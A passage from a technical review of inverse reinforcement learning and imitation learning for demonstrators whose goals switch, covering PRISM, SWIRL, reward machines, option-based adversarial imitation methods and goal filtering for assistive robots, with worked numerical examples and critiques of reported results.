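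Sheng and colleagues built a test grid in which the demonstrator becomes frustrated. A hidden counter rises by one at each barrier, and the chance of changing goal is 0.15 times the count, up to 0.9. The counter returns to zero after a switch. They call the switching provably non-Markovian, which is true if the mode is only the current goal, but the switching is Markovian if the mode also includes the count. The probability stops rising at a count of six, so a hidden Markov model with 14 modes (two goals times seven counts, from zero to six) and the barriers as observed events could represent the switching exactly.

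PRISM had the highest held-out score on 1,024 simulated runs, with hierarchical inverse Q-learning close behind. The paper's text says PRISM also had the lowest error in recovering both policies, but its table shows this for only one of them. For the policy that heads for the goal, the simplest method, a single reward, had an error of 2.06, compared with 2.40 for PRISM and 2.51 for hierarchical inverse Q-learning. For the policy that gives up and turns back, PRISM did best, with an error of 5.60 compared with 6.12 and 6.74 for the other two. The comparison didn't include SWIRL, which could have made switches depend on the barriers.

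On the 238 labyrinth trajectories that Ke and colleagues used, PRISM with three modes scored −0.65 and SWIRL scored −0.73. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 for the observed action. The three modes again looked like water, home and explore.

### Whether the score is a prediction

The network's input at step t includes the action at step t. If the held-out score uses the resulting weights, the model already has the action it is supposed to predict. Suppose the network puts all its weight on shop mode when the walker turns left, and all its weight on park mode when she turns right. Each turn then gets a probability of 0.9, for a score of −0.11. Even an observer who always knew her current goal would score only −0.33 without seeing the action first. The probabilities given to left and right at one junction add up to 1.8, so they don't form a valid probability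 distribution. An algorithm that maximises this score could go further and reach zero by using one mode as a label for "left" and another for "right".

Sheng and colleagues don't give a formula for the held-out score, so it is unclear how much of PRISM's lead over SWIRL comes from this. SWIRL's score is a true prediction because it comes from the forward pass, where the mode probabilities at each step depend only on earlier actions. Several details suggest that PRISM's labyrinth fit did not collapse into labels for actions. Two penalties discouraged the weights from changing between steps, and the scores stayed well below zero. A preliminary version that used only the previous mode and previous observation also reached a similar log-likelihood, though its reward maps were harder to interpret. Delaying the action input by one step and rescoring everything would show how much of the lead remains.

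Sheng and colleagues switched off the penalties for the other data, including BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of people steering a robot arm. They grouped the camera images into 2,048 states and the arm's movements into 32 actions. With four modes, they found segments they could name as approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling. The gripper closes in the "grasp" segment, and closing it is part of the action that the network receives, so this mode may be little more than a name for certain actions.

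The scores also kept rising as they added modes.

| Modes | Labyrinth | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

The PRISM paper describes the labyrinth scores as levelling off from four modes, but the step from three to four gains 0.06, not much less than PRISM's lead of 0.08 over SWIRL. The robot arm scores don't level off, and four modes were chosen because the segments became too short to interpret from five onwards. Steady gains would be expected if the weights leak the current action, since more modes allow a closer match to each action. They would also be expected if the states leave out something important, such as where the object is. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations or show that operators have four goals.

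A single goal could easily produce all four phases. Someone who wants a cup on a shelf has to reach for it, grip it and carry it. If the state includes whether the cup is in the gripper, one fixed reward for the cup being on the shelf is enough to explain the behaviour throughout the task.

### Recovering the machine from behaviour

If events drive the mode, an analyst can try to recover the reward machine. Shehab and colleagues do this without being told the rewards, the nodes or which states count as events. They assume that the demonstrator foresees how the machine will change nodes and follows a Boltzmann policy on the enlarged state. Their method compares pairs of histories that end in the same place. If the villager stands at the same point in the lane and tends to walk one way after visiting the well and the other way after visiting home, the two histories must have led to different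 nodes. Each such pair is a constraint, and a solver looks for a machine that satisfies all the constraints with as few nodes as possible. A second stage then finds the rewards.

They prove that histories of length |S| × n² contain all the constraints that matter, where |S| is the number of places and n is an upper limit on the number of nodes. That is 100 steps for a grid of 25 cells with two nodes, and 1,143 for the labyrinth with three. There are astronomically many histories of that length, so they also develop a version that requires only selected extensions of a trajectory. The method also requires the action probabilities after each history, and nobody can estimate those from a history that occurs once.

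Perfect data would narrow the choice to machines that produce the observed behaviour, but there may be several of these. The method still suggests a way to check whether events or chance drive the mode. For the villager, two nodes are enough however long the histories are. For the walker who changes her mind by chance, the probability of a left turn is 0.692 after one left turn, 0.722 after two and 0.725 after three, and other sequences give new values. The solver would need more nodes to fit exact data as the histories grew longer. With real data, the analyst would have to ignore small differences and see whether the number of nodes settles.

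### How much would have to be missing

Another approach keeps one reward and measures how much hidden information it would need to explain the behaviour. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) starts with an example in which doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure and the dataset omits blood pressure, then under standard IRL B appears better and the doctors appear to make a mistake a quarter of the time. An analyst who trusts the doctors would find it more reasonable to conclude that the dataset is missing information.

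The method first fits one reward to all the trajectories and freezes it. It then adds small adjustments to the reward separately for each trajectory, centres each adjustment on a region of the observed states, and penalises their total size. The measure of missing information is how large the adjustments must be to make the actions look nearly optimal.

In simulated navigation tasks, the observed position didn't reveal whether the demonstrator would go left or right at a branching point. The measure was 1.2 with one branching point, 1.1 with two that depended on the same hidden fact, and 2.7 with two that depended on separate hidden facts. The adjustments also appeared at the branching points, where they were needed.

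In records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, the measure was 13.66 when the state contained only the time. Adding variables that carry little information about the treatment reduced it only to 13.56, while adding all the recorded variables reduced it to 5.63. With all the variables included, allowing the adjustments raised the match with clinicians' actions from 63 to 89 percent. But the method fits the adjustments to the same actions it then matches, using up to 120 numbers for each patient's stay, so this rise isn't a gain in prediction. The drop from 13.66 to 5.63 is better evidence, because it shows that the recorded variables account for much of what had looked like hidden information.

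Mathematically, though, adjusting the reward separately for each trajectory gives each trajectory its own reward. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues would attribute the same differences to several intentions. Benac and colleagues are open about their choice to treat them as adjustments, which rests on a prior belief that the experts act well. Their method also can't handle the villager's round trip unless time is a recorded variable. Her adjustment stays the same throughout the trajectory, so at a given point in the lane it can't favour one direction on the way out and the other on the way home.

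### Experiments that could decide

The simplest test is to add the suspected variable to the state. For the labyrinth, an analyst could fit four models to the same trajectories: one reward, several modes, one reward with the time since the last drink in the state, and several modes with that time in the state. If the third model predicts held-out data as well as the fourth, the modes in the second were compensating for the missing time variable. If the modes still improve prediction, either the goals change or another variable is missing, and this test can't distinguish the two. When scoring each action, the analyst has to infer the mode from earlier actions only, or extra modes will seem to help regardless.

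A mouse gets thirstier as time passes, so the time since its last drink could improve predictions because it tracks thirst rather than the port's delay. Telling these explanations apart requires an intervention.

| Change to the experiment | A mouse that waits out the delay | A mouse that returns when thirsty again |
|---|---|---|
| The port refills after 30 seconds instead of 90 | Returns sooner | Returns at the usual time |
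| Each drink is twice as large | Returns at the usual time | Returns later |

A mouse that does some of each would show both effects, and their sizes would indicate which matters more. The mouse would need time to learn the new delay, so the first visits after the change would be left out of the analysis.

An intervention could also separate the walker with hidden goals from the one with a habit that imitates them. Suppose roadworks close the right turn at a random junction, so that both have to turn left. The forced turn carries no information about the first walker's goal, so, averaged over her earlier turns, she turns left at the next junction with probability 0.5. The second walker's habit responds to a forced turn as it would to a chosen one, so her probability is 0.69. With 200 forced turns from each walker, the standard error of each estimate would be about 3.5 percentage points, so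 the difference would be clear. An experimenter could likewise distinguish Heckman's third urn from his fourth by putting a red ball in someone's hand and watching whether the next draw changes. The test would fail if the roadworks changed the first walker's goal.

Predicting behaviour in a new situation is a stricter test than predicting more of the same data. In SWIRL, the switching probabilities depend on the mouse's location. If the experimenter moved the water port, the fitted model would still predict that the mouse's loss of interest in water happens at the old location. A reward machine that switches when the mouse drinks would predict the switch at the new port. Both models could fit the original recordings equally well, so the analyst should write down both predictions before the experimenter moves the port and score them without refitting.

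The same test would work for the robot arm. If someone knocks the cup out of the gripper halfway to the shelf, a fixed reward for the cup being on the shelf predicts that the operator will immediately reach for it again. A model that has only learned how often the operator switches from carrying to approaching would give this switch a small probability at any moment, whether or not the cup has just fallen.

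## Imitating behaviour that switches between sub-policies

If the aim is only to have a robot arm put cups on shelves, it may be enough to learn what the operator does in each phase and when the next phase begins, without knowing how many goals the operator had. Several imitation methods therefore learn a set of policies and a rule for switching between them, usually without inferring a reward for each policy.

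### Options

An option is a sub-policy that runs for a while and then ends. *Adversarial Option-Aware Hierarchical Imitation Learning* (Jing, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines an option by the states in which it can start, a policy π_L(a | s, o) that picks the actions while option o is running, and a probability β(s, o) that the option ends in state s. When one option ends, a higher-level policy picks the next.

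Jing and colleagues simplify this by assuming that every option can start anywhere and that the next option always differs from the last. The higher-level policy then becomes a single table of probabilities π_H(o | s, o′), where o′ is the option at the previous step. It equals 1 − β(s, o′) if the option stays the same, and otherwise β(s, o′) times the probability of picking o next. Without the second assumption, different probabilities of ending an option could produce the same switching behaviour. For example, a walker who ends her option with probability 0.4 and then picks the shop or the park at random changes goals as often as one who ends it with probability 0.2 and always picks the other.

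This table is a transition matrix that depends on the place, as in the model of Nguyen and colleagues. However, unlike a mode's policy, an option's policy doesn't have to follow from a reward. Options also suggest that the demonstrator chooses the next option, whereas a change of mode, such as becoming thirsty, may not be a choice.

A demonstrator can use options without changing its reward. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) models a person as having one reward and a set of ready-made routines, or options, and choosing among them with a probability that rises exponentially with their value. People might rely on these routines because planning every step is too hard. Finding options in a recording is therefore not evidence that the reward switched.

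The most direct way to learn options is behaviour cloning, which fits the policies to the recorded actions. When the options are hidden, behaviour cloning uses the EM procedure for modes without the step that computes rewards. The learner is trained only on states the demonstrator visited, so a small mistake can take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes more mistakes. If a robot has a 1 percent chance at each step of getting into a state it can't recover from, it completes 100 steps 37 percent of the time and 1,000 steps almost never.

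### Learning to fool a discriminator

Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), or GAIL, reduces this problem by letting the learner practise. The learner acts in the environment, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D(s, a) that a state and action came from the learner instead of the demonstrator. The learner then adjusts its policy to make its own steps look like the demonstrator's, and the two networks take turns improving. The objective is

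min over π, max over D: E_π[ln D(s, a)] + E_demo[ln (1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

The first average is over the learner's steps, and the second is over the demonstrator's. H(π) measures how random the policy is, and λ sets how much that randomness counts.

Suppose the walker turns left at a junction with probability 0.9, and a learner that visits the junction equally often turns left with probability 0.5. The best discriminator, D, estimates the probability that a turn came from the learner as 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36 for a left turn and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83 for a right turn. The learner's reward is −ln D, which is 1.03 for left and 0.18 for right, so it starts to turn left more often. Once it matches the walker, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for either turn.

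The final discriminator therefore gives no information about the walker's reward. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) accordingly declines to classify GAIL fully as IRL. GAIL matches the learner's occupancy measure ρ(s, a), the discounted number of times each action occurs in each state, to the demonstrator's. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the objective as minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, minus λH(π). This divergence measures how much two distributions differ.

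GAIL works without known transition probabilities and can handle continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, but it needs a simulator or a real robot to practise on. Training can also be unstable. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) compared a range of tuned methods in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* and recommended considering non-adversarial ones first.

### Where matching single steps fails

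Matching states and actions isn't enough when the demonstrator switches between sub-policies. Suppose the villager walks 20 steps to the well and 20 steps home. A learner moves up or down the lane at random at each step, except at the ends, where it has to turn back. In the long run, it visits each place and takes each direction there as often as the villager does. GAIL's discriminator therefore can't distinguish the two, although the learner takes 400 steps on average to get from home to the well.

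Li, Song and Ermon (2017) saw something similar in a driving simulator in *InfoGAIL*. Human demonstrators overtook another car on either the left or the right, but the GAIL learner overtook on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. Li and colleagues attribute this to a discriminator that checks single steps rather than whole trajectories.

Their own method gives the policy a code c, drawn at random before each trajectory and fixed until it ends. A policy π(a | s, c) could ignore the code, so InfoGAIL subtracts λ₁L from the objective, where

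L = E[ln Q(c | trajectory)] + H(c)

Q is a network that predicts the code from the learner's behaviour, and H(c) is the uncertainty about the code before seeing that behaviour. L is a lower bound on the mutual information between codes and trajectories, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. With two equally common codes, the largest possible value of L is zero if the policy's behaviour does not depend on the code, and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if every trajectory uniquely identifies its code.

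In the overtaking task, the network assigned 82 percent of the human drivers' steps to the correct side without any labels, compared with 55 percent for a standard clustering method. Li and colleagues also report that their learner drove slightly further than a person before crashing, but that experiment used no codes and added a reward for speed.

A code that stays fixed throughout a trajectory gives the whole trajectory one type, as in the clustering method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues. It can separate drivers who pass on the left from those who pass on the right, but it can't represent the villager's behaviour, which needs one code on the way out and another on the way home.

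### Codes that depend on the past

If the code can change at every step, a robot has to choose its next code before the rest of the trajectory exists. The obvious extension of InfoGAIL would guess each code from the whole trajectory, which the robot doesn't have yet. The walker's third turn helped to show where she was heading at the second junction, but a robot at the second junction hasn't seen the third turn.

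Sharma, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Directed-Info GAIL*, therefore replace mutual information with directed information, which measures how well the past alone predicts each code:

I(τ → c) = H(c) − Σ H(c_t | c₁ … c_{t−1}, τ₁ … τ_t)

Here τ₁ … τ_t is the trajectory up to the state at step t, and each term in the sum is the uncertainty that remains about the next code. The lower limit used in training is

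L = Σ E[ln q(c_t | c₁ … c_{t−1}, τ₁ … τ_t)] + H(c)

and it takes the place of InfoGAIL's L in the objective. The same network q then chooses the codes when the robot acts.

Training has two stages. The first is a form of behaviour cloning, in which q picks a new code from the current state and the previous code, and a second network predicts the action from the state and that new code. The second stage freezes q and trains the sub-policies adversarially.

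In one test, the demonstrator drew a circle clockwise and then retraced it anticlockwise, passing through every point in both directions. With two codes, the method separated the two directions. Swapping the order of the codes made the learner draw the anticlockwise circle first, an order no demonstration had shown.

The codes made little difference to scores on simulated robots. A one-legged hopper scored 3,662 with Directed-Info GAIL and 3,623 with plain GAIL. A two-legged walker scored 5,084 and 4,858 respectively, with standard deviations of about 300 or more. With cloning alone, the hopper scored only 499 and the walker 1,550. The hopper's codes corresponded to jumping, flying and landing, which are phases of a gait, and its demonstrator was a program trained on one fixed reward.

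The codes seemed more useful when a robot arm had to pick up an object and move it. Neither method succeeded until Sharma and colleagues also penalised differences from the demonstrated actions. The arm then scored −9.5 on average with codes and −12.1 without them, and without codes it often failed to close its gripper properly. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the codes help because the arm observes nearly the same state just before and just after grasping.

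### Matching the options too

Option-GAIL, the method of Jing and colleagues, trains the sub-policies and the switching rule together. It extends the occupancy measure to include the current and previous options:

ρ(s, a, o, o′) = E[Σ γ^t × (1 if step t has state s, action a, option o and previous option o′, otherwise 0)]

and looks for the policies π_H and π_L that minimise the difference between the learner's ρ and the demonstrator's. Jing and colleagues prove that only one pair of policies produces any given ρ. The random wanderer now fails the test, because half its steps under the option "go to the well" lead home.

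The demonstrations don't record which options the demonstrator was using. The algorithm therefore uses the Viterbi method and the learner's two current policies to find the most probable sequence of options behind each demonstration. It then trains a discriminator D(s, a, o, o′) on the labelled steps, improves both policies against it, and labels the demonstrations again. Jing and colleagues prove that this never makes the learner's match to the demonstrator worse if the labels are sampled from their distribution given the data and each round of training succeeds. Their program uses the single most probable sequence instead of sampling, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it. They report that it converged in practice, but the options it converges to may not be the ones the demonstrator used.

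They compared the method with several others, including one that learns options but whose discriminator sees only states and actions.

| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | Cloning with options | Options, but matching only states and actions | Option-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 3,656 | 535 | 971 | 3,697 | 3,700 |
| Two-legged walker | 5,006 | 2,788 | 3,094 | 3,688 | 4,837 |
| Four-legged robot pushing a box | 117 | 55 | 89 | 21 | 95 |
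| Arm closing a microwave door | 150 | 39 | 90 | 57 | 101 |

Matching the options made the largest relative difference in the box task, where the robot has to push a box aside before entering a room. Cloning with options came close in that task, probably because the demonstrations had 50,000 steps, compared with 1,000 to 5,000 in the other tasks. The amount of data may also explain why plain GAIL did badly on the hopper here but well for Sharma and colleagues, who had 50 demonstrations.

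The table favours the methods that practise, because it reports the best score each one reached at any time during training. Someone without the true reward couldn't tell when to stop training to get that score.

### Discriminators that keep a reward

Henderson, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *OptionGAN*, give each option its own discriminator and treat its output r_o(s) as that option's reward. The total reward in a state is

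R(s) = Σ π_O(o | s) r_o(s)

where π_O(o | s) is the probability of choosing option o. The discriminators compare only states, so the method doesn't need the demonstrator's actions. But each option lasts one step and the next choice depends only on the current state. The villager would have the same option at a given point in the lane whichever way she was going.

The main test used demonstrators trained under four strengths of gravity, from half to one and a half times normal, and a learner that practised under normal gravity. With four options instead of a single reward and policy, the hopper's score rose from 2,775 to 3,464, and a running robot's rose from 1,296 to 2,219. The options partly sorted the demonstrations by gravity, so here they acted more like types of demonstrator than modes within one demonstrator's behaviour. The experiment also doesn't show that a finished reward function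 carries over to a new environment, because the discriminators kept training while the learner practised in it.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) changes the discriminator so that something like a reward remains at the end. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), in *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, give its form as

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)]

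where D is now the probability that the step came from the demonstrator and f is the function to learn. The learner's reward is ln D − ln (1 − D), which equals f(s, a) − ln π(a | s).

When the learner matches the walker, D is one half, so f(s, a) must equal ln π(a | s). That is ln 0.9 for a left turn and ln 0.1 for a right turn, and the difference of 2.2 remains after training. GAIL retains less than this, but unless the analyst restricts f, the result is still only Rawat and Rust's extreme case of a reward that records habits.

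Chen and colleagues extend the method to options by treating the previous option as part of the state and the next one as part of the action. The function becomes f(s, o′, o, a), and π(a | s) becomes π_H(o | s, o′) π_L(a | s, o). This gives one fixed reward on a larger state, in which changing options can itself be rewarded. The learner plans across its own switches, as a demonstrator who foresees them would. Chen and colleagues also add a directed-information term. When the options are hidden, they alternate between sampling them from a network and training, as in EM.

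This scored 3,502 on the hopper, 4,354 on the walker and 114 on the box task, averaged over three runs. Chen and colleagues report that Directed-Info GAIL did worse than plain GAIL, which they attribute to its two separate stages, although Sharma and colleagues had found the two methods about equal. The results for Option-GAIL are harder to reconcile. Jing and colleagues reported a score of 3,700 for it on the hopper. Chen and colleagues say that every baseline did worse than the reduced versions of their own method, the weakest of which scored 1,841 on that task. Reporting the best score in training may explain some of the gap, since Chen and colleagues saw Option-GAIL's performance fluctuate. None of these scores show whether the learned f is useful in a new environment.

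*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the approach to many tasks, so that demonstrations of one task help in learning skills for another. *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) looks for a reward function for each option without adversarial training. Under these reward functions, no small change to the demonstrator's sub-policies or the rules for ending them would earn more reward. The method never has to solve the decision problem to find them.

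### Options that collapse or flicker

A discriminator that compares only states and actions does not reward a learner for using more than one option, since a single option that imitates all the behaviour can match the demonstrations as well as four can. Chen and colleagues argue that Option-GAIL can also end up using a single option when the demonstrations have no option labels, because its objective does not strengthen the link between an option and the robot's behaviour.

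Jing and colleagues found no such collapse on the hopper. They allowed between two and six options, and the learner used three whenever it had at least three. Unused options do no harm. Sharma and colleagues also found similar phases with four codes and with eight. But when Jing and colleagues labelled the demonstrations at random instead of inferring the options, the learner almost stopped switching and scored worse.

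An information term is one remedy. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, removing it lowered the hopper's score from 3,502 to 1,841. But the term favours distinct, predictable codes even when the demonstrator had nothing corresponding to them.

Another remedy is to penalise uneven use of the options, but this can force a learner to use more options than it needs. When Henderson and colleagues trained a learner with four options and a strong penalty, it used each option between 21 and 27 percent of the time. With a weak penalty, it used only two options, 62 and 38 percent of the time, and often learned faster. They also penalise options whose outputs are correlated, so that each specialises in different states.

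The opposite failure is switching too often. A code that alternates regularly is easy to predict from the past, so directed information doesn't discourage it. In the circle task, Sharma and colleagues' method at first divided the drawing into semicircles. Each code still called for only one direction at any point, so this fitted the demonstrations just as well, but it needs three switches where one is enough. They fixed it by adding a penalty to the first stage of training:

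Σ [1 − c_{t−1} · c_t / max(|c_{t−1}|, |c_t|)]

If each code is a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, a term is 0 when the code stays the same and 1 when it changes, so the sum counts the switches. Like the sticky prior for modes, the sum encodes the analyst's belief that phases last. The analyst could not have learned from the demonstrations alone that "clockwise" and "anticlockwise" were better descriptions than four semicircles.

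### When a policy is enough

A learned sub-policy suits the conditions in which the learner practised. If the operator's arm gets a longer gripper, the old movements may knock the cup over. A reward for the cup being on the shelf would still apply, and the robot could use it to work out new movements. A policy for walking to the bakery doesn't show whether the walker wants bread or likes the street. An unrestricted reward for each mode wouldn't show this either, so the analyst loses little by not inferring one. The analyst loses more when there are good grounds for assuming a simple reward, such as one for reaching a single subgoal.

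Sub-policies may be enough for a robot that will repeat the same job in the same workshop, and recent work in robotics continues to look for them. *HiMaCon* (2025) learns "manipulation concepts" at several time scales from unlabelled recordings, and reports that they make imitation more effective when demonstrations are scarce. *Imitation Learning via Discrete and Rhythmic Primitive Composition* (2026) starts from a library of movements, such as reaching and wiping, with one example of each, and infers which of them make up an unlabelled demonstration. Fixing the library in advance avoids collapse into a single option, but the library has to contain the right movements.

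*ELMO* (2026) learns to divide each trajectory into segments of varying length. It trains a planner and a decoder together, representing each segment by a compact code that the decoder combines with the robot's current observations. On a block-handling benchmark that its developers built to rule out shortcuts, it succeeded 38.6 percent of the time, while every baseline stayed below 5 percent. The paper describes each segment as having an "intent", such as reaching, grasping or lifting, but one goal could explain all three, as with PRISM's robot arm.

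## Following a person's changing goal while assisting them

A robot that helps an operator has to act while she is still moving, whereas one that imitates her can learn from finished recordings. When helping, the robot can therefore run only the forward pass of the two passes that EM uses to find the modes.

### Filtering with a switching term

Let b(t, m) be the probability that the person has goal m, given her actions up to step t. After each new action, the robot takes one step of the forward pass:

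b(t, m′) = π(a_t | s_t, m′) Σ τ(m′ | m) b(t − 1, m) / Z

where Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The sum allows for a change of goal since the last step, and a filter that assumes a fixed goal replaces it with b(t − 1, m′).

Suppose a user steers a robot arm towards either a cup or a bowl. At each step she moves towards the object she wants with probability 0.9 and towards the other with probability 0.1, so each move is nine times more likely under one goal than the other. A fixed-goal filter, which assumes her goal never changes, starts with even odds and after ten moves towards the cup gives odds of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to 1 that she wants the cup. If she then changes her mind, each move towards the bowl divides those odds by nine. Ten such moves in a row would return the filter to even odds, but she still moves towards the cup a tenth of the time, so it takes 12.5 moves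 on average.

With a switching probability of 0.05, old evidence can't pile up in this way. Before each move, the probability that her goal is the cup is at most 0.95, however long she has been heading towards it. One contrary move lowers it from 0.99 to 0.65, and a second lowers it to 0.16.

| Switching probability | Probability of the cup after ten moves towards it | After one contrary move | After two | After three |
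|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Responding faster to a change of goal also causes more false alarms. A user who wants the cup throughout makes two stray moves in a row about once in 100 moves. If the robot uses a switching probability of 0.05 and changes its help when the probability that the user wants the bowl reaches 0.8, it will wrongly switch to the bowl about that often. Waiting until the probability reaches 0.95 reduces this to about once in 1,000 moves, but the robot then needs at least three moves, instead of two, to detect a real change of mind. With a switching probability of 0.2, a single stray move makes the bowl the more likely goal.

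Even an explicit correction would not change the fixed-goal filter's conclusion. Suppose the user makes ten moves towards the cup and then says "the bowl", words that are 99 times more likely if she wants the bowl than if she wants the cup. The fixed-goal filter would still give odds of 35 million to 1 for the cup. The filter with a switching probability of 0.05 would lower the cup's probability to 0.15.

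### How people judge a change of direction

People who see someone turn around must also decide whether that person made a mistake or changed goals. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compared observers' judgments with four models. All four assume a Boltzmann policy but differ in their assumptions about the goal. The last-move model is the changing-goal model with the goal redrawn at every step, so it uses only the latest move.

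| Model | Current goal | Goal at an earlier moment | Route from a new starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The numbers are cross-validated correlations with people's average judgments in three experiments. In the experiment on current goals, 16 participants watched a dot, described to them as an alien, move across a 17-by-9 grid with a wall and three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. There were 99 such animations.

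The most informative animations had a gap in the wall. In one, the dot went around the wall, although the gap was a shorter way to goal B. Its next few steps suited goals A and B equally well, and people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because a dot heading for B would have used the gap. Then the dot took one step that clearly led towards B, and people switched to B. The fixed-goal model still rated A more likely. The last-move model predicted the switch but not the earlier preference for A. Only the changing-goal model closely matched both judgments.

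The models agreed on most other animations, so looking at the last move alone does almost as well overall. The experiment is good evidence against the fixed-goal model, but the evidence for remembering earlier moves comes from a small group of trials.

The changing-goal model fitted best when the probability of a change after each move was 0.25. This parameter seems to be the chance of redrawing the goal, since setting it to 1 makes successive goals independent. A redrawn goal can be the same as before, so with three equally likely goals, 0.25 would correspond to a switching probability of about 0.17, or an average of six moves per goal. If so, people expect goals to change more often than a filter setting of 0.05 implies.

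In the experiment on earlier moments, 16 participants saw an alien's whole path and then judged which goal it "had in mind" at a marked point. The fixed-goal and subgoal models make the same prediction for every point on a path, so they were bound to do badly if people's answers varied from point to point. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have encouraged people to infer goal changes.

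The subgoal model did best when people had to predict a new route. In this task, 23 participants saw paths that bent on the way to a goal, then chose between a direct and an indirect route from a new starting point. If paths from different starting points all made a large detour through the same square, people expected the next path to go through it too. The changing-goal model treats each detour as a change of mind, so it predicts further arbitrary changes instead of the same detour. A robot using this model would make the same error with someone who always fetches a spoon on the way to the bowl. The spoon is part of her plan, so the robot should help her get it next time.

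The experimenters drew all the paths, so these results are about what observers believe about goals, not how often people change them. They still matter for robot design because users may expect a robot to understand their movements roughly as another person would.

### Mistakes that look like a change of mind

Someone may also turn back because she planned badly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who looks only a limited distance ahead, carries out that partial plan, and plans again when it ends. The amount of search varies at random, so some plans are much more short-sighted than others.

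One simulated maze contains three gems, locked doors, and single-use keys. An agent that wants the blue gem needs two keys but picks up only one, then has to go back for the other. A switching filter with a Boltzmann policy could easily infer a change of goal from this. The planning model instead treats the return for a second key as evidence that the agent wanted the blue gem all along. It can also infer the goal of an agent that wastes its only key and can no longer reach the gem.

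The algorithm, sequential inverse plan search, is a particle filter like the one Blevins uses for hidden econometric states. Each particle contains a possible goal and a partial plan for reaching it. The algorithm extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of that plan or departs from it, so it does not have to solve the decision problem for every goal in advance.

The algorithm can propose a discarded goal again when the agent comes close to it. The revived goal must still account for the whole trajectory from the start, so this step doesn't model a switch between goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume one goal per trajectory, so the algorithm can correct an early guess but can't represent a person who changed her mind.

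In the gem maze, sequential inverse plan search ranked the right gem first 74 percent of the time after a quarter of each trajectory, compared with 44 percent for Bayesian IRL using a Boltzmann policy. For Bayesian IRL to be workable there, it had to be given a list of the states the agent would visit. After three quarters of each trajectory, sequential inverse plan search was still at 74 percent, while Bayesian IRL had reached 80. Sequential inverse plan search therefore recognised the goal earlier, which matters for a helper, and was faster, taking 0.86 seconds per step instead of 7. Some of the test trajectories came from the same planning model that the algorithm assumes, which favours it. But it also ranked the right gem first 79 percent of the time after three quarters of each trajectory from five human players.

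In a small pilot study, eight people judged the goals in ten trajectories, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their average judgments correlated more strongly with the planning model's inferences (0.89) than with those of Bayesian IRL (0.51).

Ideally, a robot would allow for both bad plans and new goals. Suppose the user moves the arm close to the cup, then backs away for three steps in a row. If she still wants the cup and planned well, each step back is a slip with probability 0.1, so three in a row have probability 0.001. Suppose also that, on nearing the cup, she has a 10 percent chance of noticing that she approached from the wrong side and a 5 percent chance of deciding on the bowl instead. Either would make her back away with probability 0.9 at each step. The mistake is then twice as likely as the change of mind, and further steps back would not alter that ratio. To tell the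 two apart, the robot needs to see a move that is more likely under one explanation than the other, such as turning the gripper towards the cup's handle. Until it sees one, it does better to help her back away than to pull the arm towards the bowl.

### Learning an unlisted reward during the trajectory

All these filters choose from a list of possible goals. Liu and Zhu (2024), in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead adjust the parameters θ of a reward function after every observed step. The loss for step t is

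−γᵗ ln π_θ(a_t | s_t) + (λγᵗ/2) |θ − θ₀|²

The first term is small if the reward makes the observed action likely. The second keeps θ close to θ₀, a starting value learned from related tasks, because one unfinished trajectory provides little data. The constant λ sets how strongly the second term does this.

Liu and Zhu use the current policy to simulate the rest of the person's partly observed trajectory. They compare the completed trajectory with one simulated entirely from the start, and move θ one step in the direction that makes the observed behaviour more likely. Comparing only the observed part with an equally long simulation would treat the current step as the last and ignore where the person may be going.

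In a simulation of a person walking to a target, the inferred reward roughly located the target after 60 of 140 steps and precisely after 80. In another simulation, where a robot had to run at an unknown target speed, the learner performed about as well as the demonstrator after seeing 40 percent of the trajectory. Without the starting value from related tasks, it needed more than 90 percent.

The reward stays fixed in all these experiments, and the loss is poorly suited to a goal that changes. The factor γᵗ gives later steps less weight, so with γ = 0.99 the hundredth step counts 37 percent as much as the first. The updates also shrink as the trajectory goes on. To follow a changing goal, the method would have to give recent steps the most weight.

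### Help weighted by the probability of each goal

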